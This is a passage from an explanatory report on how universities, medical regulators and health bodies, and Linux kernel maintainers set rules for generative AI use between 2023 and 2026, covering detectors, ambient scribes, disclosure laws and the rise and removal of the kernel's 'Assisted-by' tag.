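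Many universities now treat AI detectors as weak evidence at most. LaFrance (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied the flagship public university of each American state and found widespread warnings against relying on a detector alone in misconduct cases. Some universities discouraged detectors entirely, while others let staff treat a detector's result as a first sign that needed other evidence. Lodge and colleagues say detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible".

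In England and Wales, students can take unresolved complaints to an independent body, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA had received few complaints about AI, according to its *Casework note*, and almost all came from students who had faced misconduct procedures. The low number is only mildly reassuring, because students normally have to finish their university's own procedure first, and many probably give up before then.

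Switching off detection software doesn't end accusations either. For *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues interviewed 20 American university teachers. One, whose university told staff not to use detectors, called enforcement "just sort of a trust situation". Another relied on personal impressions and gave students the benefit of the doubt, and a third admitted that their sense of what AI text looks like might be biased. Teachers' hunches have no published error rate and may well be less accurate than the best detectors.

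### Universities make the teacher's discretion official

LaFrance found that all 50 flagship universities left decisions about students' AI use to individual courses. He examined roughly 400 web pages and documents, collected in January 2025 and updated that August. Of the 50 universities, 44 gave instructors sample syllabus statements. These typically ranged from a ban to free use, much as Lance Eaton's shared document had in early 2023. Only 17 universities mentioned AI in their academic integrity codes. Fifteen required students to disclose AI use, and another 34 recommended disclosure.

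The universities were stricter about data than about coursework. Forty-six had central guidance on which AI tools staff and students could use or what information they could enter. On coursework, the universities mainly gave instructors the authority to decide what students could do. The University of Idaho recommended against writing a specific policy on AI.

LaFrance thinks the universities adopted similar policies partly because they faced similar pressures and uncertainty, and he cites DiMaggio and Powell's account of why organisations become alike. Letting instructors decide also fitted the authority they already had over their courses, so universities might have done this even if instructors hadn't improvised their own rules. This makes it hard to tell how much those rules influenced policy.

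Universities differ on whether students may use AI when an instructor hasn't set a rule. *Governing Generative AI at Stanford* (Escobar Repullo, Lombardo and colleagues, 2025) compares two defaults. Stanford treats using AI like getting help from another person, so a student may not have it do most of an assignment. Columbia bans AI on assignments and exams unless the instructor explicitly permits it. A student can probably ask a chatbot for comments on a draft at Stanford, if a friend's comments would be acceptable, but needs permission at Columbia.

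Much of the burden of this flexibility falls on students, since someone taking five courses may have to learn five sets of rules. In Britain, the student advisory board of IHE, an association of independent colleges and universities, reported that expectations differed between modules and lecturers. Some students had to declare AI use without knowing how it would affect their grade. In *Nobody has handed us the rule book, so we’re writing ourselves*, Park (2026), a Duke University undergraduate, relays a faculty member's defence that without a blanket policy, each teacher can find out what AI does to their own subject. Park adds that a university-wide rule issued at the start of a semester might have been embarrassing by final exams.

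More central policy would not necessarily be more helpful. In *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) studied 96 British universities and concluded that most of their policies are written in the language of education, with promises of critical thinking, but serve to enforce compliance through audit trails.

### States require schools to have a policy

Schoolteachers usually have less independence than university instructors, and lawmakers have intervened more directly in schools. In 2024 Tennessee required its school districts and public universities to adopt policies on AI. Ohio's 2025 budget law required public school districts to adopt one by July 1, 2026, and told the state education department to write a model policy they could use.

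These laws require districts to have a rule but leave most of its content to them. A district can comply by copying the model policy, and it may still let teachers decide for each assignment. The laws therefore override teachers' own rules much less than New York City's 2023 block on ChatGPT, which applied to every classroom at once. China went further in May 2025, when its education ministry issued national guidelines that bar primary school pupils from using open-ended chatbots on their own and allow more as pupils get older. The guidelines resemble a permission scale, but the ministry chose the levels and tied them to age instead of the assignment.

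A written policy also does little if teachers don't know about it. In a Gallup survey published in June 2025, only 19% of American public school teachers said their school had an AI policy. That year, 45% of school principals told the research organisation RAND that their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. Some of this gap may be due to teachers not knowing about existing policies, though the surveys asked different questions and "guidance" is a broader term than "policy". RAND also found that 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI by the autumn of 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. All these figures predate Ohio's deadline.

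### How the wording of a rule affects teachers and students

Mehreen and colleagues collected 694 policy and guidance documents from 101 highly ranked American universities and found nine recurring rules. The median university had six documents from four offices, so a student might have to combine advice from the library, the computing service and a department. AI agents did most of the work of finding and labelling passages. A researcher confirmed 331 of the 342 labels in a sample but did not check how many passages the agents had missed.

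The team then showed the nine rules to the 20 teachers and to 20 students, and asked each person to discuss three or four.

| Rule | Universities | What came up in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the instructor before using AI | 101 | Approving requests takes teachers' time, and asking can feel risky |
| You answer for errors and bias in AI output | 98 | Students largely accepted this |
| Disclose AI use | 96 | Easy to do, but a single sentence may tell the teacher little |
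| All work must be your own | 93 | Students found it vague |
| Never give AI confidential information | 92 | Few people chose to discuss it |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | A teacher ruled out AI summaries in a reading course |
| Do not generate content with AI | 91 | Some students ignored it where nobody seemed to enforce it |
| Unacceptable use brings penalties | 87 | Students feared unfair treatment, and teachers lacked proof |
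| Passing off AI content as your own is dishonest | 77 | Some students concealed their AI use |

Students' responses differed most between the rule on dishonesty and the rule on answering for errors, though both cover what students owe their teachers. One student, discussing the rule on dishonesty, said, "I pretend not to use it". That student expected a teacher to think anyone who disclosed AI use was lazy and to mark them down. When discussing the rule on errors, several students described checking AI output as their own habit, because they were the ones submitting the work. Another student recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, which made disclosure feel routine.

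Requiring students to ask permission had a similar problem. One student preferred not to ask, because the answer might be no while everyone else was using AI anyway. A rule that seems cautious to a university can therefore discourage students from discussing their AI use, even though it is meant to encourage that.

Mehreen and colleagues conclude that wording can change how people act on a rule. This is plausible but goes a little beyond their evidence, because they did not assign classes different versions of the same rule and compare the results. The two rules they contrast also differ in content, since only one threatens a charge of misconduct. Only 40 people took part, and all the teachers already had AI policies for their courses. The interviews are better evidence of why students hide AI use than of how much a new sentence in a syllabus would reduce it.

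The rule that students answer for errors also requires the least investigation. One teacher graded whatever students submitted and marked them down for mistakes, whether or not a chatbot had made them. Lawyers have a similar duty to answer for the briefs they sign, but the rule is less useful to teachers. A court mainly needs a brief to be accurate, whoever drafted it, whereas a teacher assigns an essay so that the student learns by writing it. A student can take full responsibility for a flawless essay that a chatbot wrote without having learned anything.

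## Doctors' chatbots and note-taking software, and the rules that followed, 2023 to 2026

A doctor signs a consultation note much as a lawyer signs a brief, but no opposing side checks the note. An error can stay in a patient's record for years before anyone acts on it. Patients therefore depend heavily on doctors' own habits, and doctors formed their habits with AI while employers and regulators mostly gave no guidance.

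### What doctors did unprompted

The best record comes from yearly surveys of UK general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024) reported the first survey, which ran through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for registered doctors. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reported repeat surveys from the next two years.

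| | February 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs who answered | 1,006 | 1,005 | 1,004 |
| Used generative AI in clinical practice | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Users who had used ChatGPT | 79% | 71% | 67% |
| Users who wrote up notes with it after appointments | 29% | 35% | 30% |
| Users who asked it for possible diagnoses | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Users who asked it for treatment options | 25% | 24% | 27% |

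The 2024 figures on tasks come from only 160 users, because the researchers added that question partway through the survey, after seeing how many GPs said they used AI. By 2026 the most common uses were writing letters (51% of users) and producing notes during consultations (41%).

GPs who spend time on a website and answer a survey for a £7.50 voucher are probably keener on technology than most GPs. The trend is more reliable than any single year's figure, because recruitment was much the same each year. Some of the jump in 2026 comes from software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Use of one such product, Heidi Health, rose from 4% of all the GPs surveyed to 24%. The 2026 questionnaire also listed Heidi by name, which may have prompted some GPs to count it as generative AI.

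In the 2025 survey, 95% of GPs said they had received no training on generative AI from their employer, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use it, and only 3% said their employer had forbidden it. GPs whose employers had banned AI were more likely than others to use it, but there were only 35 of them, and some employers may have imposed the ban because they had noticed people using AI.

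American doctors took up AI at least as quickly. The American Medical Association found that 66% of physicians used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. These figures aren't directly comparable with the British ones, because the association also counted older kinds of software, such as translation tools. A survey of 138 American psychiatrists in October 2023, cited by Blease and colleagues, is a closer match. In it, 44% had used the free version of ChatGPT to help with clinical questions, less than a year after its release.

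### From recording to signed note

Software like Heidi is called an ambient scribe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the hospitals and practices of England's National Health Service (NHS), describes what such products can do. A typical consultation goes like this:

1. The doctor starts a recording on a computer or phone, and the microphone picks up everyone in the room.
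2. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and some products label who said what.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. It may also draft a referral letter or suggest the standard codes that medical records use for diagnoses.
4. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and approves it, and the note goes into the patient's record.

The third step is the riskiest, because the software has to decide what matters. NHS England warns that the software may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. Someone who says "I was afraid it was angina" could end up with angina on their record. A doctor who reads the draft has a fair chance of noticing that error, but will find it harder to notice a missing symptom that the patient mentioned once.

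*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, of whom 141 said they used an ambient scribe. Of these users, 80% said they spent less time on documentation and 70% found consultations less mentally tiring. But 32% said they found errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors as significant to critical. GPs saw more errors when several people were in the room. They also saw more with two groups who often most need an accurate record, patients with complicated histories and patients whose first language wasn't English.

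### Asking the patient

About 63% of the GPs with scribes said they routinely asked for consent before recording. Most of those who asked said that no more than a tenth of patients refused. Among those who did not routinely ask, one GP relied on notices around the practice and on consulting room doors. Another had never asked permission to dictate a letter into a Dictaphone and saw "no difference", although a scribe records the patient's words as well as the doctor's.

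At two thirds, asking patients was common but hardly a settled norm, and the survey didn't cover whether GPs disapproved of colleagues who didn't ask. NHS England's current guidance allows either approach. Organisations should tell patients beforehand what the software records, what it produces and who will use the result, and give them the chance to object. They can do this in conversation and through notices, websites and social media. The guidance suggests teaching staff how to gain patients' permission but doesn't tell doctors to get an explicit yes at every appointment. Most GPs with scribes were therefore already doing more than the national guidance clearly requires.

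### Leaving out the name

Doctors who use a public chatbot have a different privacy problem, because they may have no agreement with the company about what happens to the text. The obvious precaution is to leave out anything that identifies the patient. A GP can ask about "a man in his fifties with chest pain on exertion" without giving his name or date of birth and get much the same answer. This works less well for a patient with a rare disease in a small town, because a neighbour could recognise them from the diagnosis alone.

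The British surveys recorded which tools doctors used and for what tasks, but not what they typed, so they can't show how many took this precaution. In the United States, federal privacy rules restricted how doctors share health information long before ChatGPT. The rules treat the information as anonymous once doctors have removed 18 kinds of identifying detail, including names and exact dates, and have no reason to think that what remains would identify someone. A doctor who removes these details before using a chatbot may be following a professional habit, the law or both.

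Doctors can remove identifying details before typing into a chatbot, but they can't do the same with an AI scribe. The microphone picks up the patient's voice, name and family troubles before anyone can take them out, and the note has to go into that patient's record. NHS England therefore makes organisations and suppliers responsible for protecting the data. Before using a scribe, an organisation must assess the risks to patients' data, check how the supplier stores and protects recordings, and have measures such as encryption in place. Protection now depends on contracts and security that a GP can't verify from the consulting room.

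### Reading the draft, and the fight over which products to trust

Doctors read and signed typed-up dictation long before AI, so reading an AI scribe's draft was the easiest habit to turn into a rule. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. It first published national guidance in April 2025, when many GPs had already chosen their own product.

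Six weeks later NHS England tried to override some of those choices. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written for local GPs, describes a notification dated June 9, 2025, on the safe adoption of scribes. Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. If they went ahead anyway, the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable. He said non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*.

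Scribes continued to spread after the warning. In August 2025, 14% of GPs in the survey used one, and by January 2026 about 21% were producing notes with AI during consultations. The two surveys worded the question differently, and some GPs may have switched to approved products, which neither survey would show. Still, the time scribes saved seems to have influenced doctors' use of them much more than the warning about liability did.

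NHS England required any product that summarised consultations to be registered as a medical device, at least in Class I, the lowest-risk class. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, told its members about this requirement. In October 2025 NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) made the requirement a condition of joining a new national list of suppliers, which opened in 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete.

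On July 29, 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, took a different position. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Its examples show where the line falls:

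- A scribe that drafts a summary, which the clinician edits before saving it, is not a device.
- The same scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".
- A scribe with an optional feature that suggests diagnoses is a device, even if a warning on the screen tells doctors not to rely on it.
- An AI agent that saves the note and orders tests without a clinician's approval is a device.

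Doctors' habit of reading drafts had become part of the reason for regulating the software less. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, arguing that a summary is already a judgement about what matters, and that hospitals and individual clinicians would now carry more of the responsibility when a scribe left something out. It also disliked a test that depends so much on marketing. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that the decision relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

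The change removes less than these reactions suggest, since a manufacturer can register its own Class I device without outside certification. Losing the medical device label matters less than losing the manufacturer's duty to monitor its product in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. If a scribe regularly drops one kind of symptom, each doctor sees only a few cases, and the manufacturer is much better placed to find the pattern.

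NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent the same day and co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, tells hospital leaders that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" anything a scribe generates. It also lists automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly, among the risks to manage.

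### California's exemption and Illinois's limits

American hospitals faced the same question in their patient portals, the websites where patients message their doctors. In 2023 several began testing software that drafts a reply for the doctor to edit and send. All of them kept the doctor in charge of the reply, but they differed on whether to tell patients that software had drafted it. UC San Diego Health added a line saying that the message was generated automatically and that a doctor had reviewed it. Stanford and NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, did not add one.

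California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. This notice must appear at the top of emails and letters and throughout online chats. A message needs no notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

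AB 3030 therefore made one of the hospitals' habits into law and left the other optional. The exemption's best feature is that it gives clinics a reason to have a person read every draft. Doctors may also welcome not having to disclose their use of AI, given that clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated a colleague's skill lower when AI was involved. But the law doesn't define how careful a review has to be, so a doctor who only glances at a draft before sending it gets the same exemption as one who studies the patient's record and rewrites half the draft.

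Texas adopted a different rule in 2025. Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates, and they must tell the patient about the AI even if they have done that review.

Illinois went furthest, with a therapy law that took effect in August 2025. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, but remains responsible for all of it. Before using software to record or transcribe a session, the therapist must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. These requirements turn careful clinicians' habits into legal duties, and the consent rule is much stricter than NHS England's.

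The law also bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, communicating with clients as a therapist would, or detecting their emotions, even if a therapist is willing to supervise. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy in Illinois, so companies may not sell a chatbot as a therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law protects people in distress from software that may give dangerous advice, and therapists from a cheap competitor. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members are therapists, supported it.

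### Whether doctors catch the errors

The British guidance and all three American laws rely on a clinician to find the mistakes in AI output. Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors find them in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 practising primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, each with an AI-drafted reply. The researchers had planted an error in four of the drafts, either a false statement or an omission that could harm the patient. The doctors could send each draft as it was, edit it, or start again.

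The 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each of the four errors, and between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Only one doctor addressed all four errors, yet three quarters of the group considered the drafts safe to use.

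AB 3030 would have allowed a clinic to send all those messages without a notice, provided that the doctors had read them. If 5 in every 100 drafts in a real clinic contained a serious error and doctors missed two thirds of those, about three faulty messages in every 100 would reach patients, who would have no way of knowing that a machine wrote them.

The study included only twenty doctors, and they were answering invented patients. A doctor may remember a real patient and would have more to lose from a mistake, but people who know that researchers are watching usually take more care. A test with planted errors can't measure how often doctors make mistakes in replies they write themselves, so the study doesn't prove that AI drafts make messages worse, but it does show that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct.

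*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice containing deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. All 44 had completed at least 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output, so the training that regulators recommend may help less than they hope.

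Reviewing a scribe's note is probably easier than reviewing a drafted reply to a message. The GP was in the room and can check the note against a fresh memory, while a doctor answering a message has to look up the record to notice that the draft omits a drug allergy. That advantage fades if the GP approves thirty notes at the end of the day. In the August 2025 survey, 41% of GPs with scribes corrected nearly every note, and 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. The second group may have simpler patients, or they may miss errors because they read the notes less closely or not at all.

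Newer studies of patient messages explain why it is hard to keep reading AI drafts carefully. Researchers at New York University found that using a draft saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, and that reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. In 2026 a team led from Dartmouth College analysed more than 146,000 portal conversations and concluded that drafts do not consistently reduce the work and sometimes add to it, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*. Neither finding covers missed errors. But if checking a draft properly takes as long as writing a reply, the doctors who check least save the most time, and a rule that only requires review does not change that.

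### Who answers for a missed error

In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended spreading the responsibility more widely. The commission, which the MHRA had set up a year earlier under two practising doctors, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the commission's main proposals. New AI models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they performed safely. Regulators would monitor AI devices for as long as they were in use, and the public would be able to look up the devices' safety records.

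The commission also wants manufacturers, health organisations, professionals and regulators each to have distinct duties. When a hospital buys an AI product, the contract would set out which risks the seller controls and which the hospital controls. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission as saying that this could keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, welcomed the commission's warning about clinicians becoming a "liability sink", meaning someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

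Sharing responsibility fits the evidence better than a rule that makes only the doctor responsible. If most doctors in a test overlook the same error, blaming the one whose patient came to harm won't prevent the next case, but the manufacturer may be able to fix the software for everyone. When responsibility is shared, though, each party may assume that another is checking. Fitness to Practise News' *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026) reports that the commission still expects doctors to become competent in the AI tools their work involves and to remain able to challenge the output.

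In workshops held for the commission's research, 78 members of the public put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also wanted to know when AI was involved in their care. The commission sided with the GPs who told their patients about the scribe, and proposed a new expectation that patients be told. The recommendations are not yet binding, and the government has promised a formal response.

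The bodies that discipline health professionals are at an even earlier stage. On September 17, 2026, the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health and care regulators, issued a joint statement with 38 regulators and registers. *PSA publishes Joint statement of intent on AI regulation* (Professional Standards Authority, 2026) says they will develop shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*, describes these as "high-level principles" that the signatories have yet to write. The American Bar Association had published detailed advice for lawyers two years earlier. British doctors' general standards on competence, consent and record-keeping already applied to their use of AI, but don't settle how closely they should read an AI draft.

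The principles will also have to cover much more than scribes. In the January 2026 survey, about one in seven GPs had asked generative AI for possible diagnoses, twice the share a year earlier. Blease and colleagues point out that national guidance on buying and using AI has focused on note-taking.

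## Open-source projects write down their AI rules, 2024 to 2026

Hundreds of open-source software projects already had written rules on AI by September 2026, when British health regulators were still promising principles. Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software under the terms of its licence. Its developers argue on public websites and mailing lists, so anyone can read the drafts of a rule, the objections to it and the later changes.

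In most projects, someone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and comment on. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, reads it and accepts it, asks for corrections or closes it. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers, do this by email. They call a proposed change a patch, and an accepted patch becomes a commit, an entry in the permanent history of the code. Maintainers are often volunteers, and they can need an evening to review a change that an AI tool wrote in minutes.

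Many projects also use the Developer Certificate of Origin, which kernel developers introduced in 2004 after a company claimed that Linux contained its code. It is a short statement that the contributor wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. Contributors agree to it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change.

### The first bans

In April 2024 the elected council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Its members were worried about copyright, the quality of the output and the ethics of how companies build and run the models. The council said it might exempt a tool without these problems. A month later NetBSD, another free operating system, told its developers to presume that code from a language model was "tainted", meaning its licence was in doubt. They could commit such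 code only with written approval from the project's core team.

QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, followed in June 2025, declining AI-generated code on narrower grounds. Language models learn from code under many different licences, and the legal status of their output is unsettled, so QEMU's maintainers concluded that contributors could not honestly sign the certificate for AI-generated code. Contributors could still use AI to look things up or find bugs, provided none of its output ended up in the contribution.

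None of the three projects could reliably detect AI-written code. The bans let maintainers reject a suspicious change without a long argument, but otherwise depended on contributors' honesty.

### Linux asks for a label

The kernel's developers used the same certificate as QEMU's but drew the opposite conclusion, that a person could sign for AI-written code as long as they took full responsibility for it.

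The discussion became serious in July 2025. Gilbert, in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code in a tag, a fixed-format line at the end of the commit message. Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, posted draft instructions for AI assistants that also covered attribution. One developer replied to Gilbert that the kernel had long accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests without a label, and that knowing a tool's name reveals little about how someone used it. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, Konstantin Ryabitsev thought the information belonged in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Kees Cook called a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable".

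That December, following a consensus at the annual Maintainers Summit, Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, submitted a page of rules:

- AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the certificate.
- The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.
- Contributions made with AI should carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the version of the model. Ordinary tools such as text editors don't count.

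Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied that he would apply the patch if nobody objected. About two weeks later he wrote, "Nobody screamed ... applied, thanks." The rules came out with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* notes that the promise had been to put something in writing, with no commitment to enforce it.

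Few contributors seem to have noticed the requirement. On March 30, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs* pointed out that the main guide to submitting patches didn't mention it, and added a short passage. The wording was firmer than Levin's. Contributors now "need to" acknowledge AI tools, and not doing so "may impede the acceptance of your work". A search of upcoming code that month, posted in *[RFC PATCH] checkpatch*, found the tag used to name Claude and DeepSeek models, and also "gkh_clanker_2000", apparently a joke on the initials of the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman.

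### The maintainers turn against it

On July 1, 2026, Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's core file-system code, asked why anyone needed to know which model a contributor had used. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the commit history had started to work as free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether because, apart from core contributors, "most people don't care" and would not disclose. At a minimum, he proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

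Corbet explained the original reasons within minutes, as far as he remembered them. Developers could find the commits a particular model had helped to write if a court ruled that its output infringed copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether this would ever prove useful in either case.

The next day Jeff Layton posted a patch that removed the requirement. The exchange that followed, preserved in a reply by Pinchart (2026), contains most of the arguments on both sides. Layton wrote that not everyone followed the rule, that it advertised proprietary products and that nobody knew what the information was for. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, agreed about the advertising but answered that no kernel rule is universally followed, and that Layton needed to show that most people ignored this one. He thought the tag was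 useful even when only some people added it, because a reviewer who suspects AI otherwise has to raise the subject, which upsets people. If the contributor has already mentioned it, the reviewer can move straight on to the code. Stoakes also hoped for some data, however incomplete, on whether AI-assisted patches caused more bugs.

Laurent Pinchart pointed out that most of these benefits arise during patch review, so an informal note with the submission would be enough, without a permanent tag in the history. Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the tag because it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

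There was also no agreed threshold for how much help required a tag. Someone in the thread asked about this, and distinguished a person who has a model write a whole patch in one go from one who then carefully reviews the result. Both count as "Assisted-by: LLM", but a reviewer would want to treat them very differently.

On July 22 Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put Brauner's shorter tag forward for approval. He was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy and wanted to be sure of a consensus. He also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before committing them, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy". He asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to stop this. By early September the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer asked for the model's name.

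Maintainers can strip tags because they routinely edit commit messages. The reviewer had already seen the tag by then, but removing it erased the record that Corbet wanted for tracing problems later. A contributor could follow the rule and still appear in the history as someone who had not used AI.

The silence in December 2025 turned out to be poor evidence of agreement. Developers who thought the tag pointless had little reason to object to a rule they could ignore without consequence. When Brauner did object, he found that many others shared his view, and he wrote that most people in the discussion preferred to remove the requirement, which "already happens in practice". In Bicchieri's terms, the kernel had a written rule without the expectations that make a norm. Contributors could see that others left the tag out, and that some of the people supposed to enforce the rule didn't think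 anyone ought to follow it. Stack Overflow's moderators had the reverse problem in 2023, when they wanted to enforce a ban and the company stopped them.

### The tag goes, the signature stays

Maintainers agreed to drop the requirement at their summit in October 2026, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a Russian news report. Levin, who had written the rule, also wrote the patch that removed it. He had counted the tags in the nearly finished Linux 7.3. About 10% of 18,533 commits had one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement.

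Pinchart objected that a community should set out what it expects even if some people will cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, replied that he would not have "stupid rules" against using particular tools. By that logic, he wrote, the kernel should also forbid compilers and make developers prove themselves in assembly language. This is a good argument against a ban, but it hardly applies to disclosure, because a project can ask people to mention a tool without restricting its use, as the kernel had just done for most of a year.

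Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered the removal practically certain, and by early November the section on attribution had disappeared from the Linux kernel documentation. The developers had not given up on disclosure entirely. They left unchanged a separate document on generated content, which in July still asked contributors to disclose their tools. LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's report that maintainers still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, but in the cover letter rather than the permanent record. Ryabitsev had suggested something similar fifteen months earlier.

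LPAR objects that nobody can now easily tell whether AI introduced a serious defect. That is a loss, although a record covering a tenth of commits would have missed many such defects anyway. The blog also argues that hiding which parts are AI-generated could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely machine-made text has no copyright. This seems exaggerated, because a company that copied the kernel would also copy three decades of human-written code.

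The rule on signatures stayed the same through all of this. It builds on a habit more than twenty years old, and any maintainer can easily see whether a patch has a person's name on it, whereas nobody can see whether a patch without an AI tag should have had one. A signature doesn't prove that the person read the code, just as a doctor's approval doesn't prove that the doctor read the note, but it identifies whom to ask when something breaks.

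Meanwhile, the maintainers made their demands for checking much more specific. The same page of documentation now has a procedure for anyone who uses an AI assistant to find bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant has to try to write a small program that triggers it, and stop if the bug is not real. It then has to write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it could not test. It must never send anything itself, so that a person reviews the result first. The reason given is that maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. Maintainers are also using AI to check patches, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Posch reports that Jakub Kicinski, another kernel developer, announced in August that there was funding to run several leading models on each patch, partly to use each model to filter out the others' false findings.

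### Why tags undercount AI use

The 10% figure is a lower bound on how much AI contributed to Linux 7.3. It leaves out AI-assisted patches from people who had never heard of the tag, concealed their use, or thought a little help didn't count, as well as patches whose tag a maintainer removed. Overcounting is probably rare, since few people would claim to have used AI when they hadn't. The figure also doesn't measure how much of each tagged patch came from a model.

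Missing tags would have caused trouble for Stoakes's hope of comparing bug rates too. Suppose that 1,000 commits turn out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Commits | Commits with a bug | Bug rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, tagged | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| AI-assisted, not tagged | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| No AI | 700 | 21 | 3% |

In this example, 4.7% of AI-assisted commits have a bug, compared with 3% of the others. A researcher who has only the tags would find bugs in 2% of tagged commits and 3.7% of the rest, and might conclude that AI makes code safer. The comparison is misleading because the people who add tags are also the ones who check their code, which is plausibly true of real contributors too. Collecting more commits would not remove this bias.

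Other projects have the same problem whenever disclosure depends on the contributor. Research from before AI gives little reason to expect people to follow contribution rules closely. A study by Elazhary and colleagues compared projects' written guidelines with what developers did and found that most projects departed from the process they prescribed.

### What 281 policies require

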